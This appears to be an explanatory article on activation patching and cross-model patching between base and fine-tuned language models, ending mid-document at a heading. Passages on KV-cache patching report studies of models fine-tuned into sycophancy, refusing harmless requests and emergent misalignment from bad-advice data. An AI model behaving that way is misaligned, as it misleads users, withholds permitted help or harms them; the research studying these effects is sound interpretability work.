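# Cross-model activation patching and circuit comparison between base and fine-tuned language models

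## What would it mean for two checkpoints to share a circuit?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is one saved set of those weights. Developers usually train a model in two stages. They first train it on a very large general corpus to produce the base model. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as chat transcripts or arithmetic problems, which produces another checkpoint with different weights.

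When fine-tuning makes a model better at a task, it may be strengthening machinery the base model already had or building something new. The difference matters for mechanistic interpretability, the effort to recover the algorithms a network's weights implement. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of this research studies models at the end of pre-training, while deployed models usually go through more training afterwards. An analysis of the base model carries over if fine-tuning preserves the machinery, but otherwise researchers have to start again with each checkpoint.

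### Components, edges and circuits

The models are transformers, which keep a vector called the residual stream at each token position. The stream starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each component reads from it and adds its output to it. Attention heads move information between positions. Some of a head's weights determine which earlier positions it reads, and others determine what it writes. MLP layers (small feed-forward networks) process each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token.

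Since components communicate only by adding to a shared stream, researchers can draw the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from one component to a later one whose input includes the first one's output. A circuit is a subset of nodes and edges that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when researchers ablate the rest, overwriting its outputs with something uninformative. This working definition depends on the method. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the circuit researchers find varies with how they draw the graph, select edges and score the result.

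*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) describes a much-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means, for example, continuing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The circuit has 26 attention heads, and its main route has three steps. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it lowers later heads' attention to "John". Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

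### Patching activations within one model

The main tool for finding such circuits is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations. The right answer is "Paris".
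2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output. The right answer is now "Rome".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the value saved from the clean run.

If the third run's output moves towards "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experimenter repeats the test for every head or layer of interest.

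Researchers usually measure the effect of a patch by the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". They normalise the effect as (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), so that 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery. For example, if the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the patch recovers 6/8, or 75%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this metric because a component that raises both logits equally cancels out, and because logits add up in roughly the way the residual stream does. Probabilities don't add up this way, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. However, a patch that simply damages the model also lowers the logit of "Rome", the corrupted run's favoured answer,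 which looks like partial recovery, so it helps to check the two logits separately.

Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run (noising) tests whether the clean activation is necessary to keep the behaviour. The two tests can give different results for the same activation. If a component needs correct input from both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't bring the behaviour back, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If correct input from either A or B is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, and corrupting A alone doesn't break it. Denoising can also overstate a late component's importance, because its saved activation already reflects clean versions of everything upstream.

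Ablation does not need a specific second prompt. The experimenter replaces a component's output with zero, its mean over some dataset, or its value on another input. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant. They instead used the mean over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name appears at a given position, but removes information about which name it is and whether it repeats.

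Ordinary patching measures a component's total effect, because everything downstream of it responds to the change. Path patching isolates a direct effect. The experimenter changes what one head sends to a chosen receiver, holds the other attention heads at their original values, and recomputes everything after the receiver. This distinguishes two arrangements that look alike under ordinary patching. In one, head A influences the output only through head B. In the other, A writes directly to the output, and B also reads what A writes and amplifies it. Wang and colleagues traced their circuit backwards this way, first finding the heads that act directly on the logits, then the heads that act on those.

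Zhang and Nanda showed that patching results depend on choices of method, such as how the prompt is corrupted. They compared adding random noise to the encoding of the key tokens with swapping those tokens for similar ones, as in the Colosseum example. For factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak of importance in MLP layers around layer 16, and the peak was two to five times lower with token swaps. On the IOI task, the two methods picked out different sets of heads. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states that did not occur in training. As tentative evidence, they report that the Name Mover Heads still attend mostly to one name with swapped tokens, whereas with noise their attention splits almost evenly between the two.

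The metric and the choice of tokens to corrupt also mattered. Two heads in the IOI circuit push against the correct name, and measuring by probability missed one of them. The correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Corrupting the second mention of the subject missed most of the Name Mover Heads, while corrupting the first two names revealed all three under almost every variant. Zhang and Nanda recommend token swaps and logit difference. Analyzing two checkpoints with different settings can therefore identify different circuits even if the checkpoints share the same one.

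### Faithfulness

A candidate circuit's faithfulness is how closely its performance matches the full model's when the circuit runs alone. F(M) is the full model's score on the task, and F(C) is the score when everything outside the circuit is ablated. In the IOI study, F is the average logit difference. F(M) is 3.56 and F(C) is 0.46 lower, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance.

Later papers express this as a ratio, but they don't all use the same one. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) uses F(C)/F(M), with accuracy as the score. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 − |F(M) − F(C)|/F(M). The formulas agree as long as the circuit does worse than the model. They differ when it does better, which can happen if the circuit leaves out heads that make the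 right answer less likely. For example, a circuit with 110% of the model's score gets 1.1 from the first formula and 0.9 from the second.

A circuit can be highly faithful without being complete. If a model has two identical sub-circuits working in parallel, either of which is enough, each alone is perfectly faithful but misses half of what the model does. Something like this happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They therefore also tested completeness by checking whether the circuit and the model still matched after removing the same components from both. Their circuit passed when the components were chosen at random but failed when the researchers searched for bad cases, where the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

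### Four claims in one phrase

Against this background, "both checkpoints use the same circuit" can mean at least four things.

Two checkpoints can share a circuit in the sense that the task depends on the same heads and MLP layers in both. A stricter meaning is that the same edges matter, since a model could keep every head but change which heads read from which. Many experiments can't distinguish between these. Bayat Makou and colleagues observe that most circuit studies preserve all outgoing connections of a selected component, rather than only the edges the search selected. On a simple copying task, this practice raised apparent circuit accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a test that keeps whole components provides little evidence about whether two checkpoints share edges.

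Sharing a circuit can also mean that both checkpoints compute the same intermediate variables, such as "the name that occurs twice", or that they compute those variables with the same weights, which fine-tuning left more or less unchanged.

Two checkpoints can use the same components but send different information through them. Suppose checkpoints T and P both solve the IOI task perfectly, with the same heads and the same edges. On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the S-Inhibition Heads in T transmit the name to avoid, "John", while those in P transmit the position to avoid, that of the second name in the sentence. Both signals lead to "Mary". Ablating the heads would hurt both checkpoints, and a list of important components would be identical for the two.

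An interchange intervention shows that the two checkpoints use the same components to carry different variables. It sets an internal variable to the value it takes on another input and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. We run each checkpoint on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", save the S-Inhibition output, and insert it into the run on the original sentence. In checkpoint T, the inserted output still signals "avoid John", so the answer remains "Mary". In checkpoint P, it signals "avoid the first name", which is Mary in the original sentence, so the answer changes to "John".

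Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small carry signals about both a name and its position, with position having the greater effect. Altering the position information from upstream heads produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that came from patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Changing the name while keeping its position produced less than 8% of that drop. Fine-tuning could in principle shift the balance between the two signals without changing which heads matter.

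The opposite also happens, and here the evidence comes from real checkpoints. Tigges and colleagues followed models from the Pythia family through pre-training on 300 billion tokens. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over. Yet the measures they built to track the steps of the IOI algorithm stayed fairly stable at every model size they tested. Here the variables apparently persisted while the components changed. (This was pre-training rather than fine-tuning, and a single simple task.)

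Very different weights can compute the same variables. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hard-coded transformers to solve a small puzzle by known algorithms, then generated 100 variants of each with different architectures and weights but the same algorithm. A head's output can also change while its weights stay the same, because it depends on the head's input too. If the S-Inhibition Heads mostly pass on what earlier heads wrote, fine-tuning only those earlier heads could turn checkpoint P into something closer to checkpoint T.

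One difficulty with the claim about variables is that a circuit may not have a unique set of them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) and enumerated the possible explanations. Many different sub-networks reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single sub-network had several consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed. It is unclear whether larger language models are as ambiguous. Still, it seems safer to say that two checkpoints both pass the test for a particular variable than that they run "the same algorithm".

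### The dispute over fine-tuning

The two best-known comparisons of base and fine-tuned models seem to disagree. Prakash and colleagues studied how Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it track which object is in which box, and concluded that fine-tuning enhances an existing circuit. Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models on arithmetic and other mathematical tasks, and reported that the circuit's nodes stay largely stable while its edges change substantially. They contrast this with the earlier result and attribute the difference to the tasks, because Llama-7B could already track the boxes fairly well, while their own models started out poor at the mathematics.

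That may be right, but the studies also tested different claims. Prakash and colleagues checked whether the heads that matter in the base model still suffice in the fine-tuned models, and examined what information those heads carry. This gives evidence about components and variables. Wang, Hu and colleagues searched for a new circuit at each stage of fine-tuning and counted the nodes and edges that differed, which gives evidence about components and edges. A model could keep its important heads and its variables while many of its edges change, in which case both reports would be true.

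To find where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues also introduced cross-model activation patching (CMAP), which inserts activations from the fine-tuned checkpoint into a run of the base model on the same input. *Weight Patching* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary patching, which compares two inputs in one model.

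## What does patching fine-tuned activations into the base model measure?

In cross-model activation patching, the fine-tuned checkpoint is the donor, which supplies the activation, and the base model is the recipient. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on an input and save the output of a chosen component, such as an attention head.
2. Run the base model on the same input and record its score.
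3. Run the base model again, but overwrite the component's output with the saved one. Later components recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream.
4. Score the patched run, and average the scores over many inputs.

Patching several heads at once overwrites all of their outputs, so only components outside the set can respond. The method also assumes that the base model can use activations from a checkpoint with different weights, which may not be true after fine-tuning.

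The recovery fraction normalises the result as in ordinary patching, but by the gap between the checkpoints:

R = (patched − base) / (fine-tuned − base)

Suppose the base model has an accuracy of 0.66 and the fine-tuned model 0.82. A patch that raises the base model's accuracy to 0.74 closes 0.08 of the 0.16 gap, so R is 0.5. A negative R means that the patch moved the base model's accuracy away from the fine-tuned model's, and an R above 1 means that the patch moved it past the fine-tuned model's.

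The formula also works when fine-tuning makes a model worse. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and found that post-training on average made their answers less sensitive to the difference. In such a case, full recovery means the patched base model distinguishes the two as poorly as the fine-tuned donor does.

The recovery fraction is easy to confuse with the ratio of patched to fine-tuned performance. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that patching 16 directions of the activation space at layer 18 recovers about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. That figure is such a ratio, so it includes whatever the base model could already do. In the example above, the base model reaches 80% of the fine-tuned accuracy without patching.

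The result also depends on whether experimenters average before or after dividing by the gap between the checkpoints. *Weight Patching* divides on each input and then averages. It can do this because its score, the similarity between an internal state and a reference direction, is continuous, although an input with a very small gap can dominate the average. With accuracy, the gap is zero on many inputs because both checkpoints are right or both are wrong, so experimenters have to average the accuracies before dividing.

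### The box-tracking experiment

Prakash and colleagues wanted to explain why training on arithmetic had made Llama-7B better at keeping track of objects. Each of their prompts places seven objects in seven boxes labeled with random letters, then asks what is in one of the boxes. A shortened version is "The key is in Box R, the cup is in Box M. Box M contains the", and the answer is "cup". Nothing moves between boxes, and a random guess among the seven objects is right 14% of the time. The context names the object before the box and the question reverses the order, so that the model can't answer by finding matching text and copying what follows.

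The three fine-tuned models all started from Llama-7B. Vicuna-7B was trained on conversations shared by users, while Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on the same synthetic arithmetic problems. Goat-7B was trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, while FLoat-7B was trained by updating the original weights directly. On 500 prompts, accuracy was 0.66 for Llama-7B, 0.67 for Vicuna-7B, and 0.82 for each of the two arithmetic models.

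The circuit that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama-7B has 72 attention heads in four groups. Structure Reader heads collect information about a box at the first mention of its label. Position Detector heads read this information where the question repeats the label, and compute the correct object's position in the context. Position Transmitter heads carry the position to the last token. There, Value Fetcher heads use it to attend to the object and copy it to the output.

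The team did not use this list of heads for the cross-model patch. They also searched for circuits in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B and found larger ones, with 175 heads each. In three of the groups, they patched only the heads that a separate test had tied to the group's main role. They patched all the Structure Reader heads because they did not understand what those heads do.

| Group | Heads in Llama-7B's circuit | Heads patched from Goat-7B | Heads patched from FLoat-7B |
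|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Reader | 5 | 39 | 38 |
| Position Detector | 20 | 18 | 22 |
| Position Transmitter | 7 | 15 | 13 |
| Value Fetcher | 40 | 56 | 60 |

Patching in the Value Fetcher heads' activations from either fine-tuned donor raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that donor's level. Patching the Position Transmitter heads raised it substantially, but by less than that. Prakash and colleagues do not mention a gain from the other two groups of heads. They conclude that the fine-tuned models' Value Fetcher heads output an enhanced representation of the correct object, and that their Position Transmitter heads send better positional information.

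Vicuna-7B was not a donor, and it would have been a poor one. It is one percentage point more accurate than Llama-7B, or five prompts out of 500, so any patch that happened to correct five answers would have a recovery fraction of 1.

The experiment shows that the base model can use the donor's activations directly. Prakash and colleagues found this notable because the fine-tuned models could have encoded the same information in different directions or at a different scale. It also shows that whatever fine-tuning improved is present in what the Value Fetcher heads write to the residual stream. It does not show whether the heads themselves improved.

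Fine-tuning can change both a head's weights and the input it receives. Write f for the function that the weights compute and z for the input. The difference that the patch carries over has two parts:

f_ft(z_ft) − f_base(z_base) = [f_ft(z_ft) − f_base(z_ft)] + [f_base(z_ft) − f_base(z_base)]

The first bracket is the change in the head itself, and the second is the change it inherits from components upstream. Cross-model activation patching transfers their sum. Suppose that arithmetic training had improved only the Position Detector heads. In the fine-tuned run, the Value Fetcher heads would receive a more reliable position, attend to the right object more often and write its name to the output. Copying that output into Llama-7B would close the whole gap, even though the weights of the Value Fetcher heads had not changed at all. (Transplanting a head's weights instead of its activations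 is one way to separate the two parts.)

### Recovery by construction at late sites

The problem is most severe at the end of the network. Let h be the residual stream at the last token after the final layer. The model computes its logits as W·norm(h), where norm is the final normalisation and W is the unembedding matrix. If fine-tuning left norm and W unchanged, patching the fine-tuned h into the base model must produce the fine-tuned logits. The recovery fraction is then 1 for every task, whether fine-tuning changed one early layer or all of them.

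Real fine-tuning may alter the normalisation and the unembedding slightly, but this seems to make little difference. Laubrock built hybrids that took all their layers from one checkpoint and either the final normalisation and output layer or the initial token embedding from the other. In 15 of 16 cases, the hybrid's sensitivity was within 0.05 of that of the checkpoint that supplied the layers, and the largest difference was 0.12. By comparison, post-training lowered sensitivity by 0.34 on average across model families. Laubrock used these cases to check that the hybrids worked properly, which is the right use for them because the outcome is known in advance.

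The Value Fetcher result is a milder case of the same thing. These heads write at the last token, where the model forms its answer, and their output is largely the answer itself. The team patched 56 of the 68 Value Fetcher heads in Goat-7B's circuit. The 68 heads lie between layers 11 and 31, and nine are in layer 31, the last of Llama-7B's 32 layers (numbered from 0), so no later attention head can respond to a patch there. Full recovery from patching so many heads, some of them late in the model, is weak evidence that the improvement originated in them.

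*Weight Patching* limits this problem by measuring recovery at an internal site. It studies instruction following and scores each patch by how far it restores a particular direction in the residual stream at a middle-to-late layer. Components after that layer cannot affect the score, so they cannot score highly just because they are close to the output. *Weight Patching* still treats a high score as a sign that a component gathers or routes the relevant signal, which may have arisen in earlier components. On a task that requires answers in capital letters, ablating a few of the top-ranked heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little.

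### Plotting recovery across depth

Recovery is more informative when the experimenter repeats the patch at many depths. Suppose the patch replaces the whole residual stream, at every token position, after layer k. At k = 0, only the token embeddings come from the donor, so recovery is close to 0 unless fine-tuning changed them much. After the last layer, recovery is 1, as above. At intermediate depths, the patched run is equivalent to a hybrid model with the donor's first k layers and the base model's remaining layers.

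The useful information is where the curve rises. If recovery is 0.2 after layer 10 and 0.9 after layer 14, then the donor's layers 11 to 14 do something that the base model's layers 11 to 14 don't do with the same input. This narrows the search to four layers, whereas a single measurement of 0.9 after layer 14 would be compatible with a change in any layer up to 14.

Patching token positions separately can show which ones carry the effect of fine-tuning at each depth. After the last layer, only the final token's stream produces the answer, so recovery is 1 there and 0 at all earlier positions, again by construction. At shallower depths, information about the text may still be at the text's own tokens because attention heads have not yet moved it. Laubrock patched 12 depths and several sets of positions in OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage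 of training. From the middle of the network onwards, the states at the positions after the text (the question and the cue for an answer) transferred the effect of fine-tuning, but the states at the text itself did not. Before the middle, the text positions contributed in one of the two models.

The hybrids showed that the responsible weights were in the early layers of both models. A researcher who patched only the last token near the top of the network would have recovered the same behaviour and could easily have concluded, wrongly, that fine-tuning had changed how these models finalise their answers.

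The curve from a layer sweep can also be hard to interpret. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) patched activations from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base model, one layer at a time, using 80 pairs of responses in which people had preferred one to the other. The score was the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The gain was concentrated around layer 8 of 16, and late layers had little effect. Chaudhury concludes from this that alignment is localised in the middle of the network.

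The weak effect of late layers is odd, however. If the patches replaced the whole residual stream, a patch after the last layer should have reproduced the tuned model's score almost exactly. A small late effect would then mean that the two checkpoints scored about the same and that the middle-layer hybrids overshot both. Or the patches may have replaced only part of the stream. Chaudhury reports changes in the raw score instead of recovery fractions, which makes it harder to tell which explanation is right. The result is also tentative because it comes from one pair of models and 80 pairs of responses.

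### Why separate recoveries need not sum to one

Recovery fractions can overlap between groups of heads, so R = 0.6 does not mean that a group accounts for 60% of the improvement. In the box-tracking results, patching the Value Fetcher heads alone recovers all of the improvement, and patching the Position Transmitter heads also recovers a large part of it. The two groups lie on the same path. A better signal from the Position Transmitter heads changes where the Value Fetcher heads attend, so both patches bring in some of the same improvement at different points.

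Recoveries can also sum to less than one. Suppose the right answer's logit is 2 below the leading wrong answer's in the base model, and patching either of two parallel groups of heads would improve the difference by 1.5. Neither patch alone changes the model's answer, so each has a recovery of 0 when the score is accuracy. Patching both improves the difference by 3, which corrects the answer and gives a recovery of 1. Measuring the logit difference would show each group's contribution, which is another reason to prefer it, as Zhang and Nanda do. Even then, the contributions add up only if the patched components don't feed into one another and later layers respond roughly linearly.

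Redundant routes cause a related confusion. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a transformer in which layer 2 attention can solve a copying task but isn't needed, because layer 1 attention has already written the answer into the residual stream, where layer 2's feed-forward network reads it. Patching either site can restore the answer. This patching was within one model, but the same redundancy would mislead a comparison of two checkpoints. High recovery shows that an activation is enough to produce the behaviour, but the donor may normally produce it by another route.

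Comparing recoveries along a path is more useful than adding them. Patching the Position Transmitter heads closed only part of the gap. It should have closed all of it if fine-tuning had improved only position detection and those heads were the only route by which positions reach the last token. One explanation is that the Value Fetcher heads, or something else that feeds them, improved too, as Prakash and colleagues believe. Another is that the patch was incomplete, since it covered only 15 of the 28 Position Transmitter heads in Goat-7B's circuit and the other 13 still carried the base model's signal. Patching all 28 would help decide between these explanations.

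Narrower patches can also show which part of an activation matters. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* first copied the fine-tuned model's coordinates in certain planes of the activation space, which it calls Fourier planes, into the base model. This raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying a low-dimensional part of the difference between the two models' activations raised accuracy to 73.0%. The failed patch makes the successful one more informative because it rules out a specific hypothesis about what the base model was missing.

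### Controls

A patch can raise the score for reasons unrelated to the proposed mechanism, and several comparisons help to detect this.

The simplest control is to patch the same number of randomly chosen heads at similar depths. In the box-tracking experiment, the Value Fetcher patch used activations from 56 Goat-7B heads and the Position Transmitter patch from only 15, so patch size could explain some of the difference in recovery. Depth matters too, because random late heads may also carry the donor's answer. Prakash and colleagues compared their circuits with random ones when they ran the circuits in isolation, but they describe no such comparison for the cross-model patch.

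An exploratory forum post, *function vectors as a model diffing tool*, includes a random control, though with the base model as the donor. Its author copied 17 attention heads from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into a version fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The patch moved a multiple-choice safety score by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units. The comparison somewhat favours the chosen heads because they were selected using this kind of score. They also all lie in layers 12 to 19, and the post does not mention matching the random units by layer.

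The same patch also moved the score on unrelated science questions by 4.3 logits, against 0.2 for the random units, so part of the 8.0 may reflect a general shift towards correct answers. Accuracy on those questions stayed at 100%, so the patch hadn't damaged the model. More reassuringly, in a separate test on 36 held-out questions, a language model that didn't know which system had written each answer rated 27 of the patched model's answers as safe, compared with 3 before the patch and 30 for the clean model. The patch therefore closed 24 of the 27-answer gap, a recovery fraction of 0.89.

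Patching in activations from an unrelated fine-tune tests whether the gain depends on what the donor learned. Vicuna-7B would be a natural choice for the box task, because it comes from the same base model but tracks objects hardly any better. If activations from its Value Fetcher heads also raised Llama-7B towards 0.82, better position tracking from arithmetic training could not explain the gain. The denominator has to stay at the original gap of 0.16, because dividing by Vicuna-7B's own gap of 0.01 would make trivial changes look large.

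A third control takes activations from the right donor but on a different prompt. This matters because fine-tuning can add a shift that is present on almost any input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found such shifts after training on narrow topics, even when the models read unrelated text. A constant shift could raise the score without containing any information about the specific prompt.

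*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) used this control when patching individual models. Activations from the same test item gave a recovery near or above 1 in every model. With activations from other items, average recovery was negative, and all the control values were below zero. The patches therefore carried information specific to the item. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) tested 32 arithmetic word problems and found that activations from a run with written-out reasoning shifted the output of a run without it. Activations from a different question had a weaker effect, so part of the shift was apparently not specific to the question.

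In the box task, one could test the proposed roles directly by taking activations from a second prompt that has different objects but keeps the queried box in the same place in the list. If the Position Transmitter heads carry a position, their activations from this prompt should still improve accuracy. Activations from the Value Fetcher heads should instead bring in the name of the wrong object and push accuracy below 0.66.

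Finally, the patched model must still work. *Test, then Route* (2026) patches between prompts and checks whether the model switches between two possible answers. It counts a switch only if those answers together keep at least 30% of the probability. Otherwise, a patch that scrambled the output could count as a success. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) scan free-form responses for repetition loops and have another language model grade the coherence of a subset. Patching a model's own activations back into itself is a useful check on the code, since the output should not change.

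## What does patching in both directions add?

High recovery shows that an activation is sufficient for a behaviour, but not that the fine-tuned model relies on it. To test this, the experimenter reverses the patch by copying the base model's activation into the fine-tuned model on the same input. If the behaviour disappears, the fine-tuned model relies on whatever fine-tuning changed at that site. The corresponding measure is the share of the gap between the two models that the patch removes, (fine-tuned − patched) / (fine-tuned − base).

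The two patches correspond to denoising and noising within one model, and again neither result implies the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often present a successful patch as proof that they have found the mechanism, although patching other components might have worked just as well. Running both patches has four possible outcomes, and Loos and Eberle found an example of each when they swapped the stored states of earlier tokens between checkpoints.

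| Fine-tuned activation produces the behaviour in the base model? | Base activation removes it from the fine-tuned model? | Simplest interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The patched site carries the behaviour | Answering in German |
| Yes | No | The site is enough, but so are the changes elsewhere | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B |
| No | Yes | The behaviour needs the site and other changes together | Misaligned answers in the Qwen models, with the last prompt token unpatched |
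| No | No | The behaviour comes from changes elsewhere | Converting sentences into a formal notation |

The Llama example is weak. The base model already reasons step by step fairly often on these prompts, so its activations might not suppress the behaviour anyway.

Whether a site tests as necessary or sufficient can depend on how strongly fine-tuning trained the behaviour, as well as on where it made changes. Suppose a model answers in German whenever the German logit exceeds the English one. The difference is −2 in the base model, and fine-tuning adds to it at two sites whose contributions sum. If each site adds 3, the fine-tuned model's difference is +4. Patching one site gives +1 in either direction, so each site is sufficient and neither is necessary. If each site adds only 1.5, the fine-tuned difference is +1, and patching one site gives −0.5 in either direction. Each site is then necessary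 and neither is sufficient, even though fine-tuning changed the same two sites. The asymmetry comes from scoring only the final answer, since patching changes the logit difference by the same amount in both directions.

Ablating a component in the fine-tuned model cannot replace the reverse patch. If a head adds 5 to the right answer's logit in both checkpoints and fine-tuning did not change its output, ablating it may destroy the behaviour, but the reverse patch has no effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives a similar separation for two inputs to one model. The effect of a patch depends on the difference between the two runs' activations, while the effect of an ablation depends on the recipient's activation, and neither effect bounds the other.

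Patches in opposite directions don't always test sufficiency and reliance, either. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) saved one checkpoint's states on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and inserted them into the other checkpoint's run on a matching false statement. Because the inputs differ as well as the checkpoints, both directions test whether the recipient can use the donor's representation of a fact. Patches from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, while patches in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations usable and adds new ones.

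### Exchanging the key-value cache

At each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of earlier tokens to compute a weight for each, then adds up their values using those weights. The keys and values of past tokens never change, so software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. In a standard transformer, the processing of earlier tokens can affect later ones only through this cache.

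This let Loos and Eberle separate two explanations of a fine-tuned behaviour. Fine-tuning may change how the model processes the prompt, or it may change how the model chooses words while it generates an answer. They had one checkpoint generate text using the other's cache, at three levels of coverage:

- The donor supplies the cache for every prompt token except the last.
- The donor supplies the cache for the whole prompt.
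- The donor also supplies the cache for the answer. Both models process each new token, the recipient chooses the next one, and the donor's keys and values go into the cache.

Even at full coverage, the recipient uses its own weights to compute an answer from the cache, so full recovery is not guaranteed, unlike when a patch replaces the residual stream after the last layer.

The three models were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. All were already instruction-tuned, so the "base model" here is the chat model before the LoRA training. Most attention layers in Qwen3.5 keep a fixed-size running summary instead of separate keys and values, so Loos and Eberle exchanged the summary in those layers.

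Each model was fine-tuned separately on 12 tasks. Four were response conventions: answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step despite an instruction to give only the final number. Four were dispositions. Three of these used datasets of bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice, which can make a model give harmful answers on other subjects (emergent misalignment). The fourth trained sycophancy, or agreement with a user's false claims. The other four were capabilities: turning shipping lists into JSON records, parsing sentences into a formal notation, and transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols. Each task had 43 to 150 test prompts, with 20 answers sampled per prompt.

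Patching in the fine-tuned models' cache generally transferred the conventions to the base model, although lowercase writing on Qwen2.5 reached only about 48%. The dispositions transferred substantially once the patch covered the whole prompt or the answer too. With the medical dataset, for example, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time and the base model 0.0%. Patching the fine-tuned cache into the base model at full coverage raised its rate to 4.8%, a recovery fraction of about 0.67. In the reverse direction, the base cache mostly removed the conventions and dispositions from the fine-tuned models, although sycophancy required wider coverage.

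The capabilities behaved differently. The fine-tuned cache did not let the base model produce the JSON records or the formal notation, and it only partly transferred phonetic transcription. The fine-tuned models generally kept their capabilities when they used the base model's prompt cache.

The tasks suggest why. The formal notation has 117 labels for a speaker's intent and 77 for details such as dates, and they appear only in the training data, so the base model would have to produce labels it has never learned. By contrast, it can already write German when asked, and Loos and Eberle note that explicit prompting can match fine-tuning on all the conventions. They suggest that fine-tuning on such behaviours acts like a learned instruction stored in the representation of the prompt. Other researchers have trained caches that improve reasoning, so a cache can carry a capability, and the result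 here applies only to what ordinary fine-tuning stores in it.

### The positions that carry the change

Loos and Eberle also extended the patch one token at a time and measured whether the recipient's predictions looked more like those of the base model or the fine-tuned model. Their score is

s = D_B / (D_F + D_B)

where D_B and D_F are the KL divergences (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of the patched model's predictions from those of the base and fine-tuned models. A score of 0 means the predictions match the base model's, and 1 means they match the fine-tuned model's.

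A few positions produced most of the change. On Qwen2.5, the score rose quickly during the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message) for German, lowercase, step-by-step reasoning and two of the misalignment datasets. It barely moved during the user's message, then rose again at the chat-template tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. The last prompt token mattered most for the dispositions. Qwen3.5 has no system prompt, and nearly all of its change for conventions and dispositions came at the template tokens after the user's message. When every position before those tokens was patched from the fine-tuned model, the base model still scored only 0.02 to 0.17.

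These tokens are the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle infer that fine-tuning can store a behaviour at positions the model sees consistently during training, and that later tokens read it from there.

Which fixed positions matter may depend on the training prompt. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to mention goblins, each under a different system prompt. They patched the base model's residual stream into the fine-tuned model at a single layer. When the habit stayed confined to its training prompt, patching the system prompt and the user header reduced it substantially, while patching the assistant header had little effect. The pattern reversed in a model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", whose habit spread to other prompts. These patches went only from base to fine-tuned, so they show which positions the behaviour relies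 on but not which would be enough to produce it.

### Learning rate and full fine-tuning

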